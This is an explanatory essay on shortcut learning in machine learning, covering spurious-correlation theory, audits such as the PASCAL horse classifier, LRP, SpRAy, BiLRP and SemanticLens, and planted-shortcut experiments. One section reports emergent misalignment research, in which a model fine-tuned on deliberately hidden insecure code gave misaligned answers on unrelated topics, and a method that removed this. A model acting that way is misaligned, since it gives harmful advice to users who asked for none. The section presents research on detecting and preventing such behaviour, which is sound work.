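The cow photos show how such a proof can work. If the labels "cow" and "camel" are replaced with 0 and 1, the same dataset could come from someone sorting photos by animal or by terrain, with a few errors in either case. A later collection may reverse the backgrounds if the task is animals, so that shape is right 95% of the time and background 5%, or reverse the shapes if the task is terrain, which swaps those percentages. For any classifier that uses only these two cues, the scores on the two reversed collections add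 up to 100%. The shape classifier gets 95% and 5%, and the coin-tossing classifier gets 50% and 50%. The training data can't be used to tell which collection will come next, so that information has to come from elsewhere. For example, people might label the backgrounds or gather photos from places where the backgrounds differ.

### Why training often settles on the easier feature

The proof allows for the worst case, but in practice the pattern a network learns isn't random. The coloured grids suggest this, since the networks learned the corner rule every time.

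In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen tested how much networks rely on easy and hard features when both predict the label. In one experiment, each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract. The other 16 carried a hard one, which required computing an XOR. With two inputs, XOR is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, so neither input alone gives any information about the result. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did. To measure reliance on a feature, they tested the network on data in which the other feature no longer predicted the label.

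When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on the hard one, but as the easy feature improved, the network switched to it before the two were equally good. When the easy feature was right only 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more, even though the hard one would have given a higher score. The problem is therefore worse than the first premise implies, because training can favor an easy pattern over one that fits the data better.

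In a second experiment, networks classified images of coloured, textured shapes. Hermann and Lampinen first tested how well a linear classifier could recover each property from the activations of untrained networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on data in which two of the properties perfectly predicted the label. After training, colour dominated shape and shape dominated texture, the same order as before. In some layers, shape was even harder to recover than before training, although it perfectly predicted the label. The data were synthetic, but the result suggests that developers can guess which features a network is likely to use by examining it before training, which takes little compute.

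A short calculation shows why one of two perfectly predictive features can win. Suppose that each photo's activations consist of a fixed baseline plus or minus a vector a for the background and plus or minus a vector b for the shape. Cows on grass have +a and +b, camels on sand have −a and −b, and the training set contains nothing else. A simple linear classifier scores a photo along the difference between the two class averages, which points in the direction a + b. For a camel on grass, with +a and −b, the score is

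(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the classifier outputs "cow". The feature that moves the activations further determines the output, so we can treat the squared length as the feature's strength. In experiments on language models in 2026, activation differences of this kind predicted well which of two features a linear classifier would rely on. They predicted this less well when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

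Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, offer an account of that case. Their main example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 after fine-tuning a coding model on programs with security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history or personal advice. Another model had written the programs, with instructions to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would. Every example therefore contained both flawed code and traces of a malicious author, and nothing in the dataset separated the two. When the same code came with an educational purpose, the broad misalignment did not appear.

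They attribute the difference to how the effects of examples add up. Fine-tuning changes the weights by roughly the sum of what each example contributes. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 40 for each of 25 types of security flaw, and each type has its own direction. Each example contributes one unit towards the malicious persona and one unit towards its type of flaw. The persona direction then receives 1,000 units and each flaw direction only 40, so the persona is the strongest direction in the update.

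Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for LoRA, a common method that fine-tunes a model by adding a small, simply structured update to its weights. If the task part has a total size μ and spreads over r directions, and the average contribution of the unwanted trait is α, then the overlap between the strongest direction in the update and the trait is at least

1 − 2μ/(α√r) − a term that shrinks as the dataset grows

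With μ/α = 0.2 and r = 16, the middle term is 0.1, so in a large dataset the overlap is at least about 0.9. The result assumes that α is much larger than μ. They defend this assumption by arguing that the pretrained model assigns a low probability to a malicious author behind ordinary coding tasks, so learning the trait produces large updates. That is plausible for a malicious persona, but a shortcut that the pretrained model already considered likely could violate the assumption, and then the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

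To test the account, they fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters, found the strongest directions, and then fine-tuned it again from the start while removing those directions from each update. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code, as intended, in 93.9% of held-out tests, and 59.1% of its answers to general questions counted as misaligned. Most of those answers were incoherent, and excluding incoherent answers lowered the figure to 4.0%. With the directions removed, both misalignment figures were 0%, and the task score was 92.3%. The 93.9% task score therefore did not show what else the model had learned.

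Building models whose parts have fixed meanings may not avoid these problems. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, a forum post, illustrates this with a thought experiment. A programmer fixes the rules of a chemistry simulation and searches for a starting state that predicts some observations, expecting to read the state as atoms. But the search may find a state in which the simulated atoms form a computer that runs some other predictive model. The programmer's labels for the atoms would still be correct but would explain almost nothing about the predictions.

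### Competing definitions of "spurious"

The argument so far depends on people being able to tell which pattern is the wrong one. This is easy with the cow photos, but in other cases researchers mostly apply the four tests mentioned earlier rather than the causal definition used in statistics. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* drew those tests from a close reading of 65 papers.

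Under the causal definition, a correlation is spurious if changing one thing would not change the other. Tide height correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Lowering the tide would not darken the sky, so the correlation is spurious. Yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well, and probably still would next year.

The moonlight model does better if the test is whether a correlation generalises. Puli and colleagues similarly count a feature as semantic if it relates to the label in the same way in every setting, and as a nuisance if the relation varies. But someone has to choose the settings, because no correlation holds in every possible dataset. One that still holds in another city may not hold on another continent.

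What counts as relevant depends on how researchers describe the task. ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, includes a picture of a person posing with a fish they have caught. Its label is "tench", a kind of fish. Only the fish is relevant to that label, but if the labels had also included "angler", the person would have been relevant too.

The human-likeness test is whether a person would use the same feature. People from different societies perceive some images differently, so it isn't always clear which person to compare the model with. The remaining test is whether using the correlation causes harm.

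*The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* describes a correlation that passes the test of generalisation but fails the test of relevance. Online comments that mention minority groups are more likely to be abusive, because those groups receive a great deal of abuse. This correlation is real and stable, so a system for detecting toxic comments can use it and score well on new data. But naming a group is not abuse, and a human moderator would read the rest of the comment. The system also harms the people it should protect by penalising innocent comments by and about them. The survey cites research in which such systems often rated neutral uses of "gay" or "lesbian" as highly toxic.

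A developer who tests only for generalisation will see no shortcut here. Ross and colleagues' definition of "right for the right reasons" avoids this problem by requiring that the model's rules both generalise well and agree with what experts know. This definition is stricter, but it creates a difficulty when a rule generalises and experts don't recognise it.

### Features that people cannot see

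Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image classifiers use many such features. They made tiny changes to photos so that a trained classifier gave a wrong answer, such as "cat" for a dog, and relabelled each photo with that wrong answer. To a person, the photos simply looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on them still did much better than chance on ordinary photos with correct labels. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information about what real cats look like, in a form that people don't notice.

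If so, requiring models to use only recognisable features would throw away good evidence. Many developers of medical systems want their systems to outperform doctors, which is harder if the systems can use only the cues doctors use.

This is a good reason to reject human-likeness as a general test, but it doesn't refute the four-step argument. The hidden features predicted well on photos of the same general kind as the training photos, and tiny changes to an image can reverse them. Suppose a model finds an invisible texture in lung scans that predicts pneumonia. The texture may come from the infection or from the scanner that one hospital uses. If it comes from the infection, it is a legitimate feature, even if no doctor has ever noticed it. People can't tell which source it has by looking at the scans, so a developer who wants to rely on it needs more evidence than usual.

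### Evidence about the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that people can learn about a phenomenon from an opaque model if enough scientific evidence connects the model to the phenomenon. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that critics of complex models should worry about it rather than about complexity. A skin cancer classifier has little link uncertainty because there is already good medical evidence that a mole's appearance is related to disease.

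Sullivan is right that transparency alone would not be enough. A developer might know exactly which texture a model detects without knowing whether that texture has anything to do with cancer. But the medical evidence about moles supports the classifier only if the classifier uses the mole's appearance. If it relies instead on a ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles before photographing them, that evidence is still sound but no longer bears on the model. To reduce link uncertainty, people therefore have to know roughly what the model responds to, though they may not need an account of its individual units.

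### Validation in place of explanation

The strongest practical objection is that thorough testing makes explanation unnecessary. Alex John London points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They needed only evidence that it did. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam add in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations of individual predictions are often unreliable, and they recommend rigorous validation instead.

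D'Amour and colleagues partly agree. They recommend stress tests, which measure a model on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, as the balanced cow photos do. In a passage that Datanami (2020) quotes, they advise developers to build such tests for each application rather than rely on standard benchmarks. For example, a tool for predicting medical risk may have to work for later years, other groups of patients or different hospital practices, depending on where people will use it.

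The argument's conclusion is that developers need something beyond the held-out score, and a stress test can meet that need without explaining the model. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that only an explanation is enough. If developers can list the shifts that a model will face and collect data for each, good results on those data are strong evidence that the model will handle them.

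Making the list is the difficult part. Discover Magazine's *Google Reveals Major Hidden Weakness In Machine Learning* quotes the same team calling the design of stress tests with good coverage "a major challenge". Aspirin is also an easier case than a classifier, because its chemistry is the same in every hospital, whereas hospital tags and scanners can vary.

Ross and colleagues cite a case from Caruana and colleagues that shows what testing on existing records can miss. A model for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but patients with asthma did well because hospitals had given them better care from the start. The rule would also have held in records from a second hospital with the same practice. It becomes dangerous when a hospital uses the model to decide who should receive that care, because past records don't reflect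 that change. A trial in which the model directed treatment could have exposed the problem, but some patients would have been harmed. A doctor who saw the rule could have objected before the trial began.

### When an interpretation counts as evaluation

Explanations are useful in such cases only if they are right. The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) argues that interpreting a model can be a way of evaluating it, alongside benchmarks, if the resulting claims meet three standards. A claim must be falsifiable, which means some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, which means it holds across runs and small changes to the input. It must also be predictive, which means it specifies in advance what the model will do on inputs nobody has tried.

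They use language inference to show that scores alone can leave it unclear whether a model relies on a shortcut. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Researchers found that in popular datasets a model could often get the right answer after seeing only one of the sentences, so the data contained a shortcut. But Srikanth and Rudinger later showed that models trained on both sentences don't necessarily rely on it.

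The main example is a model that translates from English to Spanish. It translates "The doctor" in "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as the masculine "El doctor", although the English gives no gender. Suppose that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. An investigator finds a neuron that is active for these sentences and causes the masculine form. The neuron could represent "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, which may be an unwanted bias, or it could represent "male" and only carry the gender of the person in the sentence.

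Every sentence in the training data fits both readings. Turning the neuron off wouldn't decide between them, because the masculine form should become less likely on either reading. Only new kinds of sentences that break the correlation can show which reading is right. If the neuron means "doctor", it should be active for a female doctor and inactive for a male teacher. If it means "male", the reverse should happen. Lee and colleagues conclude that falsifiable and reproducible claims are not enough to justify changing a model, because both readings could meet those standards.

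The cow and camel problem also arises when interpreting neurons. "Doctor" and "male" explain the neuron equally well on the original data, just as grass and shape explain the labels. Testing an interpretation only on data like the training data therefore has the same weakness as relying on held-out accuracy. Lee and colleagues cite a real case in which researchers applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into candidate features, to a language model's chat conversations. The researchers found a feature that seemed to represent refusal, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

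Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods against their standards, and none clearly meets all three. They judge that attention maps, which show how strongly a model weights each part of its input, meet none. Probing, which trains a small classifier to read a property from the activations, meets the standard of reproducibility and may meet the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which must base their predictions on expert-defined concepts, are falsifiable but not predictive. These ratings are a position paper's judgements, not measurements, and a particular study could do better or worse than its family's rating.

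## Audits of trained models

Explanation methods have led researchers to shortcuts that nobody had planted. In an audit, investigators check a trained model for signs that it relies on something irrelevant to its task. If they find a suspicious cue, they can add, remove or alter it and see whether the output changes.

### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the reliance on source tags while comparing two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One model used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the edges and textures in each region of a photograph and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. On horses, the two had almost the same average precision (80.45% and 81.60%), a measure that is high when a model ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one.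 Across all 20 classes, the neural network was 12 points ahead, so horses looked like one of the older model's strengths.

Heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution score, suggested that the two models relied on different parts of the image. The highest scores fell on the horse and rider for the neural network, but often on the lower left corner, where the tag was, for the Fisher vector model. The benchmark had been popular for years, but apparently nobody had noticed the tags.

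The researchers then removed the tag from a photograph of a horse. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. This edit and the earlier one, which made the Fisher vector model classify a car as a horse, are better evidence than the heatmaps because they would show that the model relied on the tag even if the heatmaps were wrong.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector model has separate inputs for each region of the picture, which makes it easy to learn to rely on a mark that always sits near the bottom. The neural network was pretrained on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it already had good features for horses before training on the benchmark.

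### Relevance propagation

The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. This method starts with the model's output and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, each unit i that feeds into it receives a share in proportion to its contribution zᵢⱼ, which is usually its activation times the connecting weight:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

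The shares of each unit's relevance add up to the whole, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. This conservation rule is why the pixel scores add up to the output.

The small network that computed 2c + 3t through the hidden units c + t and c shows how this works. For a tagged scan with cloudiness 0.9, the hidden units have the values 1.9 and 0.9. Their output weights are 3 and −1, so they contribute 5.7 and −0.9 to the score of 4.8. The first unit passes its 5.7 back in the ratio 0.9 to 1, which gives 2.7 to the lungs and 3 to the tag. The second passes its −0.9 back to the lungs. The totals are 1.8 for the lungs and 3 for the tag, which match the terms 2c and 3t.

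But relevance can be divided in different ways and still be conserved. Lapuschkin and colleagues use several versions of the rule, including one that passes relevance only through positive contributions. In the same small network, that version assigns all 4.8 to the first hidden unit, which then passes about 2.27 to the lungs and 2.53 to the tag. These scores also add up to 4.8, but they make the two inputs look almost equally important.

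The researchers used different versions of the heatmap method for the two horse classifiers because the models have different structures. Some of the contrast between the heatmaps may therefore come from the method. This matters more for findings that rest mainly on heatmaps, such as the comparison of how much relevance fell inside and outside the boxes annotators had drawn around objects. By that measure, the Fisher vector model relied heavily on the surroundings to recognise boats. The model also labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane", which supports this finding directly.

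They also studied a neural network that played the Atari game *Video Pinball* better than people do. Its heatmaps showed no relevance for the flippers. The network had learned to steer the ball by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. This strategy scores very well in the Atari game, but it would probably fail on a real pinball machine.

### Finding odd strategies in bulk

Someone has to look at each heatmap, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that heatmaps for individual predictions can't show that a model consistently avoids a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heatmaps for a whole class into groups.

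SpRAy first shrinks every heatmap to the same small size, such as 20 × 20, and links each one to the others most like it. It then estimates how many groups the links form. If W is the matrix of links and D is the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's number of links, D − W has one eigenvalue of zero for every completely separate group. For instance, if four heatmaps are linked only in two pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so investigators look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

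SpRAy identified four strategies that the Fisher vector model used to recognize horses. One used the horse and rider, one used hurdles and other riding equipment, and two used the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. When the researchers clustered the photographs instead of their heatmaps, they found only one main group. The tag covered too few pixels to affect how similar the photographs were, but it had a large effect on the heatmaps.

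SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the better model. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the pictures by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand and missed the shortcut.

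The two groups for a single tag suggest a weakness in SpRAy. It compares heatmaps position by position, so it separates instances of the same cue that appear in different places. A shortcut whose position varies from picture to picture might not form a group at all. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapts SpRAy to larger datasets by plotting the heatmaps on a two-dimensional map, but people must still inspect the map and decide which groups look suspicious.

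Heatmaps can also rule out a suspected shortcut, such as using hurdles to recognise horses. The neural network detected horses more often in pictures with hurdles, but its heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in mid-jump. Horses at hurdles tend to face the camera, which may have made them easier to recognise.

### Models trained without labels

The horse classifiers learned from labelled pictures. Many developers now start from a foundation model, which has learned general-purpose representations from a large dataset without task-specific labels, and train a small classifier on those representations. If the foundation model overemphasises an irrelevant feature, every classifier built on it may do the same.

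Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025) audited several unsupervised image models in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*. The figures below come from their 2024 preprint, *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. A foundation model has no diagnosis or class to explain, so they explained similarity instead. A model Φ turns two images x and x′ into vectors, and the dot product of the vectors is the model's measure of how similar the images are.

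Their method, BiLRP, divides this similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. It applies LRP to every unit k of the representation, multiplies each score from the first image by each score from the second, and adds up the results:

BiLRP = Σₖ LRP(Φₖ(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φₖ(x′))

A representation with one unit, 2t + c, shows the idea, where t is 1 for a tagged scan and c is the cloudiness of the lungs. Two tagged scans with cloudiness 0.5 and 0.2 give the values 2.5 and 2.2, so their similarity is the product, 5.5. LRP divides the first value into 2 for the tag and 0.5 for the lungs, and the second into 2 and 0.2. The two tag parts therefore contribute 2 × 2 = 4 to the similarity, the two mixed pairs contribute 0.4 and 1, and the two lung parts contribute 0.1. Most of the similarity comes from both scans having tags.

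Two images of 224 × 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, which is far too many to display, so the researchers group pixels into patches and leave out pairs that contribute almost nothing.

#### COVID-19 scans

The medical case used PubMedCLIP, a version of the foundation model CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier on its representations to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They imitated the early pandemic, when positive scans were scarce, by combining two sources. All 342 positive scans and 193 of the negative ones came from a collection on GitHub, and another 2,597 older negative scans came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

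The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test scan correctly but labeled 40% of the negative scans from GitHub as positive.

The classifier's overall score was only about six points higher than a rule could get from the source of each scan alone. The test set had 70 positive scans, all from GitHub, and 70 negative scans, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub. A rule that called every GitHub scan positive would get all the positives and 45 of the 70 negatives right, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1%.

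Kauffmann and colleagues used BiLRP to show that PubMedCLIP represents positive scans as similar largely because of written annotations on both images. They conclude that this reliance on text explains the false positives, since text doesn't separate positive from negative scans within the GitHub collection. This is plausible, but the 40% false positive rate comes from only 25 scans, so the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. The two sources may also differ in other ways that the classifier could use.

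An auditor could have found the high error rate without BiLRP by scoring the two sources separately. But with BiLRP, the auditor doesn't need to know where each scan came from, and also gets an indication of what to fix.

#### Logos and people

The researchers tested CLIP and two other foundation models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, more directly. They trained classifiers on the models' representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish from ImageNet. The BiLRP results suggested that CLIP relied on a logo in pictures of garbage trucks, and that all three models responded to the people in pictures of fish and hardly at all to the fish.

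To test the first suspicion, they put a logo on every truck picture, so the logo no longer helped to identify garbage trucks. To test the second, they kept only fish pictures with people in them and rebalanced the classes. They ran the same tests on a supervised network with the same architecture.

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, people in every picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
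| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and had almost no effect on the others. The researchers then removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy rose to 85.0% with the logo and was 85.2% on the original pictures, so the classifier had not needed the text to do well. This makes the logo finding one of the best supported in the audit. The fish test is weaker evidence because it compares two different sets of photographs, and the ones with people may be harder to classify.

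#### Missed defects

Factories use anomaly detectors to find faulty products. Because faults are rare and varied, these models usually learn only from pictures of good products and flag anything that looks different. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector that adds up the squared differences between the pixels of a new picture and those of its nearest neighbours in the training set. On five product categories, including bottles and pills, it had an average F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found.

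The researchers inserted a step that converts each picture into frequencies and back. This leaves the detector's output unchanged but lets LRP assign relevance to frequencies as well as pixels. They found that a sizeable part of the anomaly score came from fine grain in the background, unrelated to the defects.

They then shrank the pictures with a better method, one that smooths out this grain. On these cleaner pictures, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80.

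For example, suppose grain adds 5 to every score, a defect adds 6, and the alarm goes off above 8. Good products then score 5 and faulty ones 11. Once smoothing removes the grain, good products score 0 and faulty ones 6, so no fault sets off the alarm. When the researchers retrained the detector with a blurring step at the start, its F1 score was 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one.

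#### Why they blame the learning method

The source tag in the horse case was a flaw in the data, but Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the shortcuts in their audit came less from the data than from how the models learn. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and writing or a recognisable face in the image often helps. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two altered crops of the same picture, and a person in the centre is often enough for that. Neither kind of training rewards a model for representing the fish.

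The comparison between CLIP and the other two doesn't prove this, because CLIP learned from image–text pairs gathered from the internet, so its data differed too. The factory detector is better evidence because the researchers kept the pictures the same and changed only how it measures differences between pixels. When it added up absolute differences instead of squares, its F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 after the change of resizing method. When it used fourth powers, which give more weight to large differences, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.83.

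*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) gave a mathematical reason for a similar problem. In data with very many dimensions, the distances between random points become nearly equal, so a common type of detector measures little more than how far a picture is from the average training picture. Natural wood grain differs from that average in every picture, and in the heatmaps it overwhelmed the small holes that were the real defects. More training pictures would not solve this.

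If a foundation model is flawed, correcting one classifier built on it does not fix the others. In *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, the Berlin research institute BIFOLD calls foundation models "a single point of failure" for the applications built on them.

### Sorting a model's components

BiLRP shows which parts of two images matter, but a person still has to decide what those parts represent. SemanticLens, introduced in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automates some of this interpretation for a model's internal units.

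For each unit, SemanticLens collects about 30 image patches that activate it strongly. A second model, from the CLIP family, converts the patches into vectors, and their average represents the unit. The same model converts text descriptions into vectors, so the tool can measure how closely a unit matches "curved horns" or "palm tree". If nothing on the valid or spurious list matches a unit better than an empty description does, the unit counts as unexpected, and a person should examine it. A form of LRP estimates how much each unit matters for a given class.

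In an ImageNet classifier, some of the units that mattered for "Ox" matched valid concepts such as curved horns, but others matched palm trees, carts and Indian people. The researchers tested the spurious concepts with generated pictures that contained them but no ox. When a picture showed only one of the concepts, the model's ox score almost always distinguished it from a real picture of an ox. When all three appeared together, however, "Ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the pictures.

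The researchers checked 26 ImageNet classes and found spurious or background concepts in all of them, including snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". They counted a class if even one relevant unit matched a background concept. The result doesn't show how often such units change an answer.

Among the models the researchers compared, those with higher accuracy and more units per layer tended to match valid concepts better. They attribute this to more specialised units, which fits the idea that narrow layers have to store several features in the same unit. This doesn't show that wider models use fewer shortcuts. In VGG-16, an older network, many units matched neither list, so its low scores partly reflect units that are hard to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested whether people could predict what activates a unit and found no advantage for larger models.

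SemanticLens also depends on the model that labels the units. Kauffmann and colleagues found that CLIP overemphasises text and faces, so a labelling model from the same family might describe some units wrongly. An auditor could check for this by repeating the sorting with a different labelling model.

#### A melanoma classifier

The most useful test of SemanticLens was on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. The researchers listed valid concepts from the rule dermatologists use, which covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. Some of the network's units matched signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil. Others matched rulers, which counted slightly towards melanoma, or red skin and blue plasters, which counted strongly towards the other diagnoses.

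The researchers tried two repairs. In one, they deleted 40 of the 512 units in the layer before the output, choosing those that matched spurious concepts. In the other, they removed affected training pictures and retrained the network with artificial rulers, plasters and redness added at random. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean pictures. But when the researchers added a red tint to pictures without melanoma, the accuracy of the network with deleted units still fell by over 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to such cues.

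The audit correctly identified red skin as a shortcut, but the units it found didn't account for the whole effect. The network probably used redness through other units as well. Anyone who deleted the identified units and tested only on clean pictures would have believed the repair had worked.

### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

Some audits can be done without heatmaps. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines the Pitt corpus, a collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. Researchers have widely used the corpus to train models that detect the disease from speech.

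Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model on the original recordings and got 97.2% accuracy, compared with about 80% on other datasets. They then kept only the silences, joined them so that the length of each pause was lost, and trained the model again, which reached 98.9%. The same method reached 57.3% on silences from a set of Mandarin recordings.

This shows that the recordings contained a shortcut, probably background noise that differed between patients and healthy participants. To test whether a model trained on speech would use it, the researchers trained one only on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewer's. The interviewer's voice should contain little information about whether the other person has Alzheimer's, but the model was right 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. The model had most likely learned to recognise the recording conditions.

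Finally, they reduced the background noise and evened out the volume. Accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the silences and from 97.2% to 82% on full recordings. The same processing barely changed accuracy on the full Mandarin recordings, so it had probably not destroyed useful information about speech. Some of the cue may have survived, since accuracy on the silences was still 63.1%.

### What published audits leave out

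Nobody knows how many shortcuts a model trained on ordinary data has, so we can't work out what share of them an audit finds. When SpRAy revealed the blue padding, it showed that inspection by hand had missed at least one shortcut, but it could not show how many SpRAy itself had missed. An audit that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have no shortcuts or may have one that the method can't reveal.

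The published cases also aren't a random sample of models. Liu and colleagues became suspicious of the Pitt corpus because the accuracy was so high. Kauffmann and colleagues chose the five of 15 product categories on which their simple detector did unexpectedly well. These were sensible places to look, but we can't infer from them how common shortcuts are elsewhere. Researchers may also be less likely to publish an audit that finds no problem.

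This selection also affects reviews. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* lists shortcuts in many fields, including the influence of hospital identifiers and scanner properties on medical imaging models. Such a list is a good guide to what an auditor should check in a new medical model, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that the model has a shortcut or that an audit would find it.

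## Experiments in which the shortcut was planted

Researchers can avoid the limits of audits by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and then test whether an explanation method reveals the cue. If it doesn't, the method has missed a shortcut that the model is known to use.

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts to test whether feature attribution, concept tests and rankings of training examples would alert a developer who did not know what shortcut to look for.

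### Tags, stripes and blur

The researchers used three image tasks: judging a child's stage of bone development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The hand dataset had 12,282 training images in five classes, from infancy to post-puberty.

The planted cues were a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared with only one class. In the hand images, for example, the tag appeared on the pre-puberty scans. People can easily see the tag and the stripes, but the blur is hard to notice.

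To check that a model relied on a cue, the researchers defined a spurious score. For a model f, a cue and the class j that goes with it,

spurious score = P( f(x with the cue added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Suppose a model assigns 100 untagged scans to classes other than pre-puberty. If adding the tag switches 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

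They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model. Let E(x) be the explanation of an image x, let x⁺ be the same image with the cue added, and let G be an ideal explanation that highlights only the cue. With S as a measure of similarity, the three main measures are

known-signal detection = S( E_spurious(x⁺), G )

cause for concern = S( E_spurious(x), E_normal(x) )

false alarm = S( E_normal(x⁺), E_spurious(x⁺) )

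A high value is good only for the known-signal detection measure, which applies when a developer already suspects the cue and examines images that contain it. The cause-for-concern measure applies when a developer has only ordinary images. A high value on this measure means that spurious and normal models give similar explanations for those images, so the developer will see nothing wrong. A high false-alarm value means that a normal model's explanation looks like a spurious model's, so the developer may reject a sound model.

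#### The heatmap results

Adebayo and colleagues tested four attribution methods. The input gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image (50 in this study). Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by how much that pixel changed. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient but passes only positive signals back through the network's ReLUs.

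They compared heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The results for the hand X-rays were:

| Method | Tag: known signal | Tag: cause for concern | Tag: false alarm | Blur: known signal | Blur: cause for concern | Blur: false alarm |
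|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

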